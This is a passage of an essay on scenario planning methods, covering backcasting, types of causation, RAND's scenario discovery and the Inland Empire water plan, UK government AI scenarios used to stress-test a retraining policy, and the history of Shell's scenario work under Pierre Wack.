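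Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, partly address both weaknesses. They modelled Germany's energy transition with 15 factors of three states each, which gives more than 14 million combinations and requires 1,890 separate scores. A single language model played a panel of five experts and supplied the scores, each with a degree of confidence. The program then drew each score at random from a range around the agreed figure, wider where the panel was less sure, and ran the system forward in five-year steps from 2025 to 2050. Each run produces a path, and the share of runs in which a scenario remains consistent measures how much it depends on the exact scores. Ross and Ross caution that a consistent set of scores does not guarantee a coherent story, and that their method does not model sharp breaks from one kind of system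 to another. Five experts played by one model may also share its mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five people.

### Putting the links in order

Backcasting restores the order of events by reasoning back from a chosen end state. Kahn adds in *Choosing a Perspective on the Future* that the end state can be one to avoid as well as one to reach. The hospital might choose an end state in which, at hour 120, the payment network is still down and the generator is running. Just before that, a tanker must have arrived. A driver must have filled it at the depot, where the pumps run on electricity. The supplier must also have agreed to deliver without payment, so somebody must have signed an agreement before the storm, and before that somebody in the finance office must have read the supplier's terms.

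The pumps did not appear in the forward account because there the tanker never left, so nobody had reason to ask how it was filled. Kahn thought that forward and backward reasoning would give the same results if analysts did both rigorously, but that they almost never do, so the choice of direction affects what they find. He usually preferred to work forwards. An analyst working backwards may have to use unlikely steps, or adjust the picture of the present, to connect the present to the imagined outcome. Kahn accepted this risk when the aim was to draw attention to an improbable but very important event.

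Signposts are observable events that indicate which path is under way. Choosing them is the ninth of the ten steps that MacKay and Stoyanova list. For the hospital, a good signpost would be the network operator's first estimate of the repair time. If the manager hears "72 hours" at hour 4, cutting electricity use by a little over a third will make the fuel last. If the manager hears it at hour 40, the hospital will have to run on a quarter of its usual electricity. A signpost is therefore worth watching only if it appears while somebody can still act on it, and readers can't use a scenario to choose one unless it includes the times of its events.

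In a 1999 essay, the systems analyst Donella Meadows ranked twelve leverage points, places to act in a system where a small change can have large effects. Numbers such as taxes and standards are at the weak end, followed by the size of buffers, the stocks that absorb shocks. The length of delays ranks a little higher. Flows of information and the system's rules rank higher still, and the system's goals and the beliefs behind them are near the top. The hospital's larger tank is a buffer, the credit agreement changes a rule, and an early repair estimate improves the flow of information.

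The ranking fits the broken payment network well, because changing the rule does more than enlarging the buffer, but the order is reversed for the flooded road. Meadows called the order tentative and allowed for exceptions. She also passed on a warning from the systems modeller Jay Forrester that people often know where a leverage point is and push it in the wrong direction. The list works best as a prompt for questions. A group that has thought only of larger tanks can go through it and ask whether any rule, delay or missing piece of information would be easier to change.

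### Four kinds of cause

All these methods use arrows, but workshop groups seldom say what an arrow means. MacKay and Stoyanova complain that causation often goes undefined in scenario work, even though it is central. Groups tend to treat a cause as an earlier event that sets off a later one, as when a storm brings down a power line.

In a 2017 paper that Wright and colleagues summarise, James Derbyshire and George Wright argued that the triggering event, or efficient cause, is only one of four kinds of cause that Aristotle distinguished, and that a group should look for all of them. The material cause is what a thing is made of, which matters when the material can change abruptly, as water does when it freezes. The formal cause is the structure that helps or hinders action, such as a law, a regulation or a strategic plan. The final cause is what the people with power to act are trying to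 achieve.

In the hospital's case, the storm is the efficient cause. The material cause is the diesel, which thickens in severe cold and can clog a generator's filters, so a full tank may be useless. The supplier's rule about payment is a formal cause, and its fear of not being paid is a final cause. A group that looked only for triggering events would have found the storm, which it can do nothing about. It would have overlooked the supplier's rule and fear, the two causes behind the credit agreement.

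Derbyshire and Wright add that causes of different kinds can block one another. For instance, the hospital's director might persuade the supplier to deliver on trust, but the supplier's insurer might forbid it. Drawing on social theory, MacKay and Stoyanova make a related argument that futures emerge from what people do within institutions that both limit and enable them, so a single line from cause to effect leaves out too much. They applied this theory to scenarios for Scotland and the United Kingdom before the 2014 independence referendum. These arguments give good reason to expect that a group with the longer list will find more causes, but they are not evidence that it then makes better decisions.

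### When the link is not there

A chain of causes can be clear, detailed and wrong. If the fuel supplier already sends the hospital a monthly invoice, the 24-hour gap does not exist, and the manager who read the chain has learned something false. This is a serious problem for the view, because readers feel they have discovered something even when the dependency is false.

Bradfield, Derbyshire and Wright (2016), in *The Critical Role of History in Scenario Thinking*, describe how such errors arise in accounts of the past. Anyone explaining an event has to select a few causes from a vast number, and more evidence can make the problem worse by adding to the choices. Writers about the future face even fewer constraints on what they select. They can also leave out links that exist. Michael Jefferson, in a review of Shell's scenario work cited by MacKay and Stoyanova, found that until early 1974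 the company's planners had failed to take proper account of forces "already in the pipeline".

A defender can reply that a stated link can at least be corrected. The manager who reads that deliveries depend on the payment network can ring the supplier and check within minutes, but the nurse's scene can't be checked that way. Bradfield and colleagues go further and welcome disputes over causes. People who disagree about why an organisation's past turning points happened often expect different futures for the same reasons, so arguing about the past brings out assumptions they had never stated.

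The reply works well for pipes, contracts and fuel tanks, but less well for whole economies. When the investment research firm Citrini described a scenario in which AI brings on an economic crisis, economists disputed the causal chain, and they could not have settled the dispute with a simple check such as a phone call. The test should therefore be whether readers come away with a dependency they had missed and some way to check that it is real. If they can't check it, they should treat it as a question.

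### Whether the story is necessary

The hospital has 48 hours of fuel, payments will take 72 hours to restore, and no fuel can be delivered without payment. A table, diagram or small matrix can show all of this without a story about a storm and a nurse. If the scenario's value lies in the dependencies, the story may only be a way to present them.

This is largely right for a dependency that somebody already knows about, and a planner who has found the gap should send the hospital those three facts. But a story helps people find the links in the first place. Someone drawing a diagram includes the links that come to mind, while someone writing out the second day has to decide what the tanker driver does at the depot, and so has to ask who pays. Kahn also valued scenarios because they let people consider psychological, political, economic and military factors together, including the personalities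 of individual leaders, which are hard to show in a diagram. A story also gives people with different knowledge something to correct. Derbyshire, in *Use of Scenario Planning as a Theory-Driven Evaluation Tool*, recommends scenarios to evaluators of public programmes partly because they make a programme's causal logic explicit, so the people involved can debate how it might go wrong.

An experiment could settle much of this. One group of hospital managers would write a story about the outage and another would draw a diagram of it, both working from the same facts. A third party would then count the real dependencies each group found. If the diagram group found as many, scenario writers would have to defend their stories on other grounds, such as that busy people will read them.

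### Readers without a lever

Some scenarios describe events that their readers cannot change. A water company cannot make it rain, for example, and people using the basic intuitive logics method deliberately describe conditions outside their organisation's control. If a good scenario must include a point where readers can intervene, the standard workshop using this method seems to produce bad scenarios.

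Most of these cases are less of a problem for this view than they seem, because a reader who cannot change an event may still change its consequences. The company can choose where to build a reservoir, or decide not to build one. The answer to Kahn and Wiener's second question, about what an actor could do at each step, can also be "nothing", and knowing that may save people from wasting years on a hopeless plan. But some scenarios are valuable for other reasons. A story might help a coastal village come to terms with the loss of its harbour, or help outsiders understand what the loss would mean. Readers could learn a great deal from it without finding anything to do. Such a scenario meets at most the first half of the test, but it would be unreasonable to call it a failure.

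Even when a scenario shows where to act, only particular people can take each action. In the hospital outage, the finance director can sign a credit agreement and the supplier can relax a rule. A regulator can require every hospital to have a credit agreement, and a patient who depends on a ventilator at home can arrange to stay with relatives. The same scenario can give one reader many places to act and another reader none, so nobody can judge it on this test without knowing whom it is for.

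Writers can deal with this by naming their intended readers, or by listing who could act at each stage. Wright and colleagues describe a more thorough method, in which the group lists everyone who could affect an issue or be affected by it, then charts them by power and interest. Groups often confuse the two, for example by assuming that a prime minister with the power to settle a regional problem will take an interest in it, when a national crisis may be taking up all their attention. Wright and colleagues also cite research in which people who role-played others made consistently better decisions than people who only thought about what those others would do. A hospital manager who has spent ten minutes playing the fuel supplier, with bills to pay and no working bank, will have a better idea of whether the supplier would deliver on trust.

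### Causes that nobody listed

A more radical criticism is that tracing causes gives planners a false sense of control. In *Preparing for the future* (2014), Derbyshire and Wright argued that the emphasis on causes in intuitive logics limits how well the method prepares people, partly by making early warnings look more useful than they are. If the outage begins in a way no scenario described, the manager will be watching the wrong signposts. Derbyshire and Wright proposed a method to supplement or replace scenario planning that leaves causes out and treats the future as not fully determined.

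A credit agreement protects the hospital against one cause, which somebody had to foresee. A larger tank protects it for one more day against a flood, a strike, a broken payment network or something that nobody in the room has imagined. A hospital should remove the dependency if it trusts its analysis and add the buffer if it doesn't. Many hospitals would be wise to do both if they can afford it.

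This criticism shows the limits of a single chain, but the chain is still useful, because without it the manager would not have known that the credit agreement was an option. Planners have also tried to make the method itself less rigid. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) adapted intuitive logics so that people assessing risks would come to expect surprises, and reported that the adaptation worked in a controlled experiment. Another response is to start with the plan instead of the cause, and have a computer search many possible futures for the conditions that would make the plan fail.

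## The view that a good scenario shows when a plan would fail

In the drought district's workshop, the group wrote four futures and brought in the water company's options only at the end. Robert Lempert, a researcher at RAND, recommends the reverse order. The company would first state its plan and goals, then look for futures in which the plan falls short. In *Scenarios that illuminate vulnerabilities and robust responses*, Lempert (2012) proposes that each scenario should concisely summarize a policy's vulnerability, meaning a set of conditions in which the policy would fail to meet its goals.

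Suppose the company plans to repair its leaking pipes and keep its present reservoir, and wants no household to go without water for more than a day before 2041. A scenario of Lempert's kind might be a single sentence, such as "The plan is likely to fail if winter rain drops by more than a fifth while demand grows by more than a tenth." It has no characters or sequence of events, but it gives the manager two figures to watch, winter rainfall and demand.

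Planners more often predict what the climate and the economy will probably do, then rank their options. Lempert accepts that this works well when everyone agrees on how to frame the problem and on the evidence about likelihoods. It works badly under deep uncertainty, where people do not know, or cannot agree on, how actions lead to results and how likely different conditions are. A housebuilder and an angling club may never agree on how many homes the district will have in 2041, but they could agree on how many would empty the reservoir.

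RAND built this idea into a wider process called robust decision making. Participants agree on goals, uncertainties and candidate plans, and analysts look for the conditions in which each plan fails. The participants then revise the plans and the analysts test them again, aiming for a robust plan.

### Finding the failures by computer

Researchers at RAND developed scenario discovery in the early 2000s to search for vulnerabilities systematically. Groves and Lempert (2007), in *A New Analytic Method for Finding Policy-Relevant Scenarios*, applied it to water management in California. Its main steps, as ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel (2026) describe them in *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery*, would look like this for the water company:

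1. The analyst runs a simulation of the district's water supply hundreds or thousands of times with the plan in place. Each run uses a different combination of assumptions about rainfall, demand and the speed of repairs.
2. The analyst marks every run in which the plan misses its goal.
3. An algorithm searches for a region of assumptions that contains many of the failures and few of the successes, and that takes only a few conditions to describe.

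For the third step, most analysts use the Patient Rule Induction Method, or PRIM. Suppose the company has 1,000 runs, of which 200 are failures. PRIM starts with all of them and tests cutting a thin slice off each end of each assumption's range. Removing the 50 wettest runs, none of which failed, would raise the share of failures among the remaining runs from 20% to 21.1%. Removing the 50 runs with the lowest demand, four of which failed, would raise it only to 20.6%. PRIM therefore cuts the wettest runs and repeats the process on the remaining 950. After many small cuts, it checks whether adding any slices back would improve the result.

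Two figures describe a region's quality. Coverage is the share of all failures that fall inside the region. Density is the share of runs inside the region that are failures. If the final region contains 150 runs, of which 120 are failures, then:

- coverage = 120 ÷ 200 = 60%
- density = 120 ÷ 150 = 80%

The company could also choose a broader or narrower region from the same 1,000 runs:

| Conditions | Runs | Failures | Coverage | Density |
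|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain falls by over 10% | 500 | 190 | 95% | 38% |
| Rain falls by over 20%, demand grows by over 10% | 150 | 120 | 60% | 80% |
| The same, and repairs finish late | 60 | 56 | 28% | 93% |

The first region includes nearly every failure, but the plan succeeds in most of its runs, so using it as a warning would cause many false alarms. In the third region, the plan almost always fails, but most of the failures lie outside it. The middle region is a reasonable compromise, as long as the manager remembers that the plan also fails in 80 of the 850 runs outside it, or 9%. The plan is therefore not safe just because the two conditions have not occurred.

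These percentages are shares of the runs, not probabilities. If an analyst samples rainfall evenly between a 10% rise and a 30% fall, rainfall drops by more than 20% in a quarter of the runs, even if such winters are very unlikely. The 200 failures therefore don't mean that the plan has a 20% chance of failing.

Analysts also want a region that people can easily understand, and they usually approximate this interpretability by counting the conditions that define the region. Lempert illustrates the trade-off with a study of American investment in low-carbon energy research. Analysts varied the future cost and performance of eight groups of technologies, which gave 384 combinations, and marked those in which stabilising greenhouse gases at 550 parts per million would be very expensive. Progress in capturing and storing carbon dioxide was poor in every expensive case (100% coverage), but only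 40% of the cases with poor progress were expensive (40% density). Adding poor progress in transport as a second condition raised density to 65% and cut coverage to 81%. Adding poor progress in buildings as a third raised density to 94% and cut coverage to 58%. No calculation can determine which of the three descriptions is best, and Lempert leaves that choice to the users.

### The Inland Empire's water plan

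The Inland Empire Utilities Agency treats wastewater and sells imported water wholesale in western San Bernardino County, in Southern California. According to Lempert's slides on the project, its service area had 800,000 people and might add 300,000 by 2025. Groundwater provided 56% of the supply, imports 32% and recycled water 1%. In 2005 the agency completed a long-term plan to use 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water by 2025.

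The plan did not account for climate change. Few Californian water agencies had formally included it in their plans at the time, according to RAND. In 2007 RAND researchers began helping the agency test the plan. In a series of workshops, managers and local stakeholders helped decide which plans to compare, what the plans should achieve and which uncertainties to include.

The analysts then simulated the plan to 2030 in 200 runs, each with its own sequence of daily temperature and rainfall derived from climate models. The runs also differed in demand and in how fully the agency carried out its programmes. The agency and its constituents counted any run with a water shortage as a failure.

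Of six uncertain factors, three in combination explained the plan's main vulnerability:

- Precipitation falls by 10% or more.
- The amount of rain that the agency captures as groundwater falls by 3% or more.
- The recycling programme misses its goals.

The analysts named this scenario Dry, Flashy, Low-Recycling ("flashy" describes water that runs off quickly instead of soaking in). The plan ran a serious risk of shortages if all three conditions occurred, but should otherwise do reasonably well. Growth in demand was not one of the conditions, though it was an obvious worry for a district expecting 300,000 more people. The agency had partial control over the recycling condition, unlike the rain.

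Next, the analysts compared the 2005 plan with three alternatives, which added water efficiency, more groundwater replenishment, or both. The original plan averaged a slight deficit in the Dry, Flashy, Low-Recycling scenario. Extra measures could remove the deficit, but if conditions turned out well, the agency might have paid for water it did not need.

The analysts compared the costs of shortages with those of over-investment. They found that extra efficiency was worth buying immediately if the probability of the bad scenario was above 25%. In a simple comparison of expected costs, this threshold means the investment's benefit in the bad scenario is three times its net cost in the good one, because 25% × 3 equals 75% × 1. The best available estimate of the probability, drawn from climate models and the judgment of staff and stakeholders, was 30%.

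The estimate was so close to the threshold that a small error could reverse the decision. Lempert concluded that none of the four plans looked robust. The analysts and managers therefore developed adaptive plans, which commit the agency to certain investments only if it later observes specified conditions, and tested them in the same way.

The agency had therefore gone from one fixed plan to several that could respond to events. Lempert reports that these were more robust than the original, but he worked on the project, and the comparison comes from a simulation. The Inland Empire Utilities Agency later took up climate change on its own in its *Climate Change Action Plan* (2019). But California had introduced statewide climate regulations by then, so the agency may have written that plan without RAND's influence.

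### Structuring a decision and choosing an option

Lempert argues that people use scenarios both to structure decisions and to choose between options, and that a scenario made for one task may work poorly for the other. Structuring a decision means defining the problem, goals and options. Choosing means estimating what each option would lead to and weighing the trade-offs between them.

Structuring requires scenarios that widen the discussion. They should include uncomfortable futures, and people should be able to explore them without first accepting that they are likely. A water manager who doubts climate change can still discuss what the company would do after ten dry winters. If the analyst starts by giving those winters a 30% probability, the manager may spend the meeting disputing the number.

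To decide whether to spend millions on a reservoir, the company needs to know how each option performs and how likely the drought would have to be to justify the cost, not just that a drought is possible. If the scenario's makers give no likelihoods, users may invent them. Many users of an influential set of climate scenarios did so by counting the scenarios or treating them all as equally likely.

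Lempert argues that one vulnerability can serve both tasks if the analyst introduces probability late. The group first treats the vulnerability as a possibility and looks for ways to reduce it. Then it asks whether the probability is above or below the threshold at which a different option becomes better. People who put the chance of drought at 40% and 70% can both vote for the reservoir if the threshold is 25%. They also need to discuss only the few uncertainties that affect the decision. But where estimates lie near the threshold, as in the Inland Empire, people still argue over the probability.

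A project for the Israeli government used a threshold based on cost instead of probability. Ministers in a coalition had very different priorities for natural gas, so analysts compared four strategies that combined gas from Israel's deep-water fields with imports of liquefied gas. Most of the difference in the strategies' performance came from uncertainty about the ratio between the costs of the two sources. Since nobody knew that ratio, the analysts favoured developing the domestic fields while preparing for import facilities without completing them. They also considered a sudden loss of gas from Egypt, before the Arab Spring made that a pressing concern. The loss did not change the ranking of the strategies, so the ministers could choose one without settling how likely the loss was.

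Lempert also expects such scenarios to be harder for opponents to dismiss as arbitrary, because anyone can repeat the calculation that produced them. The evidence is one episode in American politics. RAND used scenario discovery to find the conditions under which renewing a federal terrorism insurance programme would fail to save taxpayers money. A supporter quoted the results in the Senate. Opponents called the analysis "insidious" in print but did not challenge the choice of scenarios.

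### Which computed scenarios people could use

PRIM's regions are boxes, with a separate limit on each assumption. Suppose the water company's plan fails whenever new homes and new factories together need more than 30 million litres a day. The failures then lie beyond a diagonal line, because 25 million for homes and 10 million for factories is as bad as the reverse. A box with separate limits for homes and factories fits that line poorly. Analysts can fix this by rotating the space of assumptions, which means replacing two of them with a combination of both. Here the combination would be total new demand, and a single limit on it would describe the failures exactly.

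Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, tested such results in two experiments. Users preferred the more accurate and simpler results that rotation made possible, but mainly when the combined assumptions were similar in concept. For example, a manager can make sense of the total water used by homes and factories. A weighted sum of winter rainfall and the price of electricity might fit the failures just as well, but it would be hard to explain to a board or to watch for.

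Parker and colleagues also interviewed experts about scenarios chosen by qualitative methods and scenarios from computer analysis. The experts found the qualitative ones easier to understand and most useful for scoping a problem. They thought the computed ones contained more relevant information and were more useful for understanding trade-offs and making choices. This fits Lempert's distinction and suggests that an organisation could use a workshop to frame a decision and scenario discovery to make it.

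Lempert was one of the researchers, so this was not an independent test. Preferences and interviews also show what people find useful, which may differ from what improves their decisions. In 2012 Lempert conceded that many claims for the approach rested on observing particular applications and needed more rigorous testing. *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) came closer to testing whether scenarios improve decisions by having people recommend a fisheries strategy with the help of scenarios or forecasts.

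### Stress-testing without a model

British officials can stress-test policies against scenarios that nobody has simulated. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives departments five accounts of how AI might develop, replacing a set the office drew up in 2023. To build the 2023 set, experts identified five important uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes, which produced 32 combinations. The office removed those that seemed implausible or incoherent, and experts chose five of the remaining 13 by vote.

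The 2026 version has six uncertainties: AI's capability, who controls and can use it, its security, its adoption, its effect on jobs, and cooperation between countries. The office scored each from 1 to 5 and rewrote all the narratives. It left UK government policy out of the narratives so that departments could add their own policies and test them. It gave no estimates of likelihood.

Imagine that a ministry offers a year's retraining to office workers who lose their jobs to AI. The scheme's goal is that most of them soon earn nearly as much as before. The ministry could work through the five scenarios like this, although the last column is a matter of judgment:

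| Scenario | AI progress | Effect on jobs | Retraining scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slows | Losses are limited, but there are few new roles and many displaced workers take large pay cuts | Probably fails |
| Open Frontier | Slows | Considerable losses, alongside broad economic opportunity | Unclear |
| Augmented Growth | Continues | Some losses and many new jobs | Probably works |
| Transformation Economy | Continues | A large share of office and professional workers lose their jobs | Probably fails |
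| Take-Off | Accelerates sharply | Widespread losses | Probably fails |

The retraining scheme struggles in Slow Burn, the mildest scenario, but works in Augmented Growth, where AI is more capable. This might surprise an official who expected the scheme to work as long as AI improved slowly. The scheme seems to need a supply of new jobs at similar pay. The ministry has therefore found a possible vulnerability without using a computer, and could consider topping up the wages of people who retrain.

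This is weaker evidence than scenario discovery would provide. Six uncertainties with five levels each have 15,625 combinations, and the ministry has examined five of those combinations. It cannot tell whether a shortage of new jobs causes most of the scheme's failures or only those in the scenarios experts happened to select. The office also concedes that more capable AI is generally more widely adopted in its scenarios, although law, culture or restricted access could prevent that. A policy that fails only when AI is very capable but little used would pass all five tests.

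The office's approach has practical advantages, however. A policy team can use the scenarios in an afternoon, and every department can start from the same futures. The office also encourages teams to write more specific versions for their own areas. These could fill some of the gaps if the teams looked for conditions that would make their policies fail.

### Plans, models and what they leave out

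Some people who need scenarios have no plan to test. A council that has just learned its coast is eroding may not yet know what it wants to protect. Lempert's method can still begin with a crude proposal or existing policy. In Israel, analysts started with simple strategies and used their failures to design better ones. But whoever writes the first plan also decides what counts as failure, and that affects every later result. If the water company kept every tap running by draining the river, analysts using scenario discovery would find no failures unless somebody had made the river's health a goal.

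Dividing runs into successes and failures also discards information. A shortage that lasts a week and one that lasts ten years may both count as failures. Analysts can instead group runs by several outcomes at once or by how they develop over time. Steinmann (2024) tries to make this approach more useful for complex problems with many actors.

The need for a simulation model is a bigger obstacle for small organisations, though some large organisations already have a model. Lempert (2016) describes a project that used the client's own hydrological model to test strategies over 24,000 possible paths, with 26 performance measures. *Climate Change and Water Utility Planning* includes case studies of robust decision making at the US Bureau of Reclamation and the Metropolitan Water District of Southern California. The method suits water agencies because they often have years of records and models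 that their engineers trust. The ministry with the retraining scheme would have far fewer records and models to draw on if it tried to simulate how employers will use AI.

Even a trusted model can mislead if it omits a dependency. In the drought district, the neighbouring company contracted to provide emergency water draws from the same river, so a drought could reduce both supplies. If the model's builder entered the emergency supply as a fixed quantity, the water would arrive in full in every simulated drought, and running more simulations would not reveal the error. A manager who had first drawn a causal diagram might have noticed that both supplies depend on the same river.

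Lempert argues that the method is good at finding surprises because it searches for failures whether or not people expect them. It can find unexpected combinations of assumptions already in the model, and a computer can check far more of those than a workshop can, but it can't find failures caused by a factor that nobody included. The American energy study, as Lempert notes, varied only the technologies and left out wider economic and political uncertainties. It could not have shown, for instance, that the plan would fail if voters refused to have carbon dioxide stored near their homes.

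A scenario built around one organisation's plan may also be of little use to anyone else. Lempert gives the example of a community considering a desalination plant. Its bad future combines a wetter climate than expected with high energy prices, which would leave it with an expensive plant it didn't need. A wetter climate would help the drought district's company, which relies on rain. This is a serious limitation in debates about climate change, where, as Parson points out, scenarios have more numerous and varied users than in other fields.

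Lempert suggests that public bodies could offer data and tools for users to make their own scenarios, instead of issuing a fixed set. A town could enter the rainfall below which its plan fails and see what evidence there is that the climate will become that dry. One drawback is that researchers would have fewer common scenarios for comparing their results. Some of the bodies that supply such information are also not allowed to discuss policy, so they would find it hard to organise scenarios around the policies that might fail.

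## The view that a good scenario changes how decision-makers think

Managers may carry on with a plan even after analysts show them exactly when it would fail. Pierre Wack met this reaction at Shell and built a theory of scenarios on it. In *Scenarios*, the first of two magazine articles about the company's experience, Wack (1985) argued that managers act on a mental model of the world and consider only the options that make sense within it. If their model has no place for an oil producer that would rather leave its oil in the ground, they will keep ordering tankers however many studies they receive. Wack said that scenarios that don't change the model are "like water on a stone".

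Wack held that a useful scenario must rest on a sound analysis of reality and change decision-makers' assumptions about how the world works. The flat two-page drought account meets both conditions, because it made the water company's manager doubt that the district had two separate sources of water.

### Four scenarios that changed nothing

In 1965 Shell introduced the Unified Planning Machinery, a computerised system for planning six years ahead on the assumption of steady growth. Longer-range studies soon suggested that the growth could not last, so the company began to experiment with scenarios. Wack made an early attempt at Shell's French subsidiary by combining two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful or scarce and whether the French government would open its oil market. He found that the four resulting futures pointed only to obvious and conflicting strategies.

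Wilkinson and Kupers (2013) explain in *Living in the Futures* that this two-axis grid was never central to Shell's practice, though many people now think of it as the Shell method. Both had worked for Shell, and they interviewed almost every surviving veteran of its scenario team. They trace the confusion to Peter Schwartz, who ran the team in the early 1980s and later promoted such grids at a consultancy.

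In 1971 the planners showed Shell's top managers four scenarios for the whole business:

- Growth continues without surprises.
- The oil-producing countries triple their tax on each barrel when they renegotiate their agreement with the companies in 1975, and economic growth slows.
- The world economy grows at only half the expected rate.
- Coal and nuclear power take business from oil.

The managers could do nothing with the set, although it covered a wide range and each scenario was internally consistent, so it would have done well on a checklist. Wack rejected the usual explanation, that managers cannot cope with uncertainty, because these managers regularly decided whether to spend $5 million or $50 million exploring for oil that might not be there. For those decisions, geologists gave them theories, surveys and comparisons with similar rock, whereas the scenarios gave them four outcomes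 without any basis for judging them.

### Three miracles

The planners responded by studying the people who would decide how much oil to pump. For each producing country, they compared its reserves with the amount of money it could usefully spend at home. The oil companies' forecasts implied that Saudi Arabia would pump 20 million barrels a day by 1985, which would earn its government far more than it could use. Inflation would erode the surplus in the bank, whereas oil in the ground would keep its value. Iran would find more oil than it pumped for about five years and less for the next five. After that, it would do better to raise prices than production.

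Wack concluded that no country had both ample reserves and ample ability to spend the proceeds. Demand for imported oil was accelerating, and Japan's total demand was growing by about 20% a year. Producers were therefore almost certain to limit supply at some point, and the main uncertainty was when.

In September 1972 the planners presented six new scenarios in two families. In the A family, a disruption to supply arrived around 1975, and the three versions differed in whether private companies, governments or nobody dealt with it. In the B family there was enough oil. Many of Shell's managers already believed something like this, and the planners now spelled out what would have to be true for them to be right. One version needed three miracles:

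- Explorers would have to find very large reserves in every major oil region. Shell's own exploration staff put the chance at 30% for each region taken singly. If there were only three regions, and success in one had no bearing on the others, the chance of finding enough in all three would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%.
- Every big producer would have to deplete its oil as fast as its customers wished and bank money it could not spend.
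- Since no spare capacity would remain, there could be no wars in the region, natural disasters or unexpected peaks in demand.

A manager can usually dismiss an alarming story and return to the old view without having to justify it, but a Shell manager who dismissed the A family of scenarios had to argue that the three miracles the old view required would happen.

Top management decided to extend scenario planning to the central offices and larger subsidiaries, and to warn the governments of oil-importing countries. The next tier of managers attended unusually long meetings and seemed to appreciate them. But over the following months, Wack found that "no more than a third" of the company's critical decision centres were acting on what they had heard, although the rest had found it interesting.

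### The rapids and the embargo

According to Wack, the planners had been trying to produce a document they would not be ashamed of later, but in 1973 they began trying to change what managers believed. They drew the future as a river that runs from calm water through rapids to a new habitat, and treated the disruption as certain.

Shell's planners also designed two "phantom" scenarios for managers who hoped the disruption would come late. One delayed it by five years, about as long as Shell took to bring a new facility into service, and the other by 15 years, about as long as it took to pay for one. Managers could then estimate how much the company would regret preparing too early.

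The planners explained their message in terms of each group's work. They told the managers who ran oil exploration and production that Shell was about to lose most of its concessions. They told those who ran refineries and sales that they would soon be working in a low-growth industry. In the past, if Shell built a refinery too soon, demand would catch up within a year or two, but that would no longer happen.

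Arab producers imposed their embargo in October 1973, and the price of oil quadrupled within months. According to Wack, many executives had been reluctant before then to build refineries and tankers more slowly. Afterwards, Shell gave its national subsidiaries more freedom in how they responded, and their managers shared an understanding of what was happening. Wilkinson and Kupers confirm that the committee of managing directors had considered a similar scenario before the crisis.

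Wack also admits that if any managers were still unconvinced, the events of October "soon made them believers". This makes Shell a difficult case to learn from, because managers at every other oil company saw the same embargo. The scenarios deserve credit only for what Shell's managers understood sooner or did better than their rivals.

### What Shell gained

Shell's rise in the profit rankings is poor evidence that its preparations helped. In the popular version of the story, as told by the training company Mind Tools, those preparations helped Shell go from the seventh most profitable oil company to the second within a year. But the price rise brought the big oil companies huge profits, and each company's share depended on where its oil came from and what it had already built.

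Wilkinson and Kupers are more cautious, and say they have "no solid examples" of Shell anticipating developments, including the oil crisis, better than other companies. They think scenarios about a particular project or country improved decisions, while the global ones helped "only indirectly". Their caution carries some weight because they admire the practice and one of them spent nearly a decade on the scenario team.

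Historians have found that oil companies other than Shell also anticipated supply problems. Andersson (2020), in *Ghost in a Shell*, writes of the "mythologization" of Shell's scenarios and notes that a BP study also foresaw that producers might restrict supply. Turnbull (2022), in *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’*, reports that other oil companies warned governments of shortages too.

Former staff disagree about what the planners predicted and when. Michael Jefferson, who became Shell's chief economist in January 1974, reports in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (2022) that the highest price in the January 1973 scenario book was $6.15 a barrel, in a future called "Energy Crisis". A year later the actual price was nearly twice that. Jefferson also dates "the Rapids" to an October 1974 planning document, written a year after the embargo began, and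 credits the phrase to a colleague, Gareth Price. Wack places the rapids in 1973, and the magazine strategy+business says Wack coined the term in 1975. If Jefferson is right, the image that supposedly prepared managers for the crisis came after it. The reasoning about Saudi Arabia and Iran would still predate the crisis, since even Wack's critics agree that the planners warned in 1972 of a disruption.

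There is also a dispute over whether the scenarios affected Shell's operations at all. Fosbrook (2017), in *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies*, argues that the method gained its standing largely through the personal authority of a few charismatic practitioners. Turnbull welcomes this scepticism but partly disagrees, having found evidence in Wack's papers that the forecasts did influence the company. Jefferson gives a smaller example from 1975, when Shell's chemicals business was considering a major expansion because sales had picked up. With some help from the medium-term scenarios, Jefferson persuaded its planners that customers were only restocking.

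The evidence therefore supports a modest version of the story, in which good analysis reached some managers before the crisis and helped others make sense of it afterwards. Nobody has shown its financial value. Wack's two articles are among the most cited in the field, yet *Revisiting and extending our understanding of Pierre Wack's the gentle art* (Burt, 2010) found that little empirical research had followed them up.

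### Why the process may matter more than the text

In the second article, also called *Scenarios*, Wack recalls hearing a well-known futurist present six "beautifully written" scenarios. Wack told the futurist that they were "impenetrable" and that managers would not know what to do with them. If the aim is to change particular people's minds, the quality of the writing matters less than how well the planners know those people and how long they spend with them.

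In the 1980s, Shell's top managers largely ignored the scenario team's work on global growth and shifts in power, partly because the planners had neglected the managers' own concerns. Kees van der Heijden, who took over the team in 1988, began interviewing Shell's leaders about their worries before anyone wrote a scenario. His successor, Joseph Jaworski, spent six months on more than 100 such interviews, each lasting three or four hours. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026), in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, judge that Shell's later scenarios, even if "perhaps less brilliant or farsighted", had a far deeper impact because senior leaders owned them. The company also had to train people and redesign its planning system.

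Research on decision support also suggests, according to Lempert, that how analysts and users work together may matter at least as much as what the scenarios contain. A company that accepts this should be wary of buying ready-made scenarios. Thomas Chermack and Laura Coons warn executives that a two-day workshop is no substitute for deep thinking, according to a summary of their advice on the blog Futurescreening (2015).

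Companies that use scenarios only because a regulator asks for them seem to learn little. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which Belinda Wade and colleagues examined climate scenarios in the public reports of 24 large Australian companies. Many treated the work as "box-ticking", and only some could point to a concrete change in their investments, business model or handling of risk. Some had relied on outside consultants, who may have done much of the learning themselves.

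The text still matters, since two pages about an easily checked contract were enough for the water company's manager. Long conversations are probably more necessary when a belief is harder to check and people have built careers on it, as Shell's managers had on the growth of oil.

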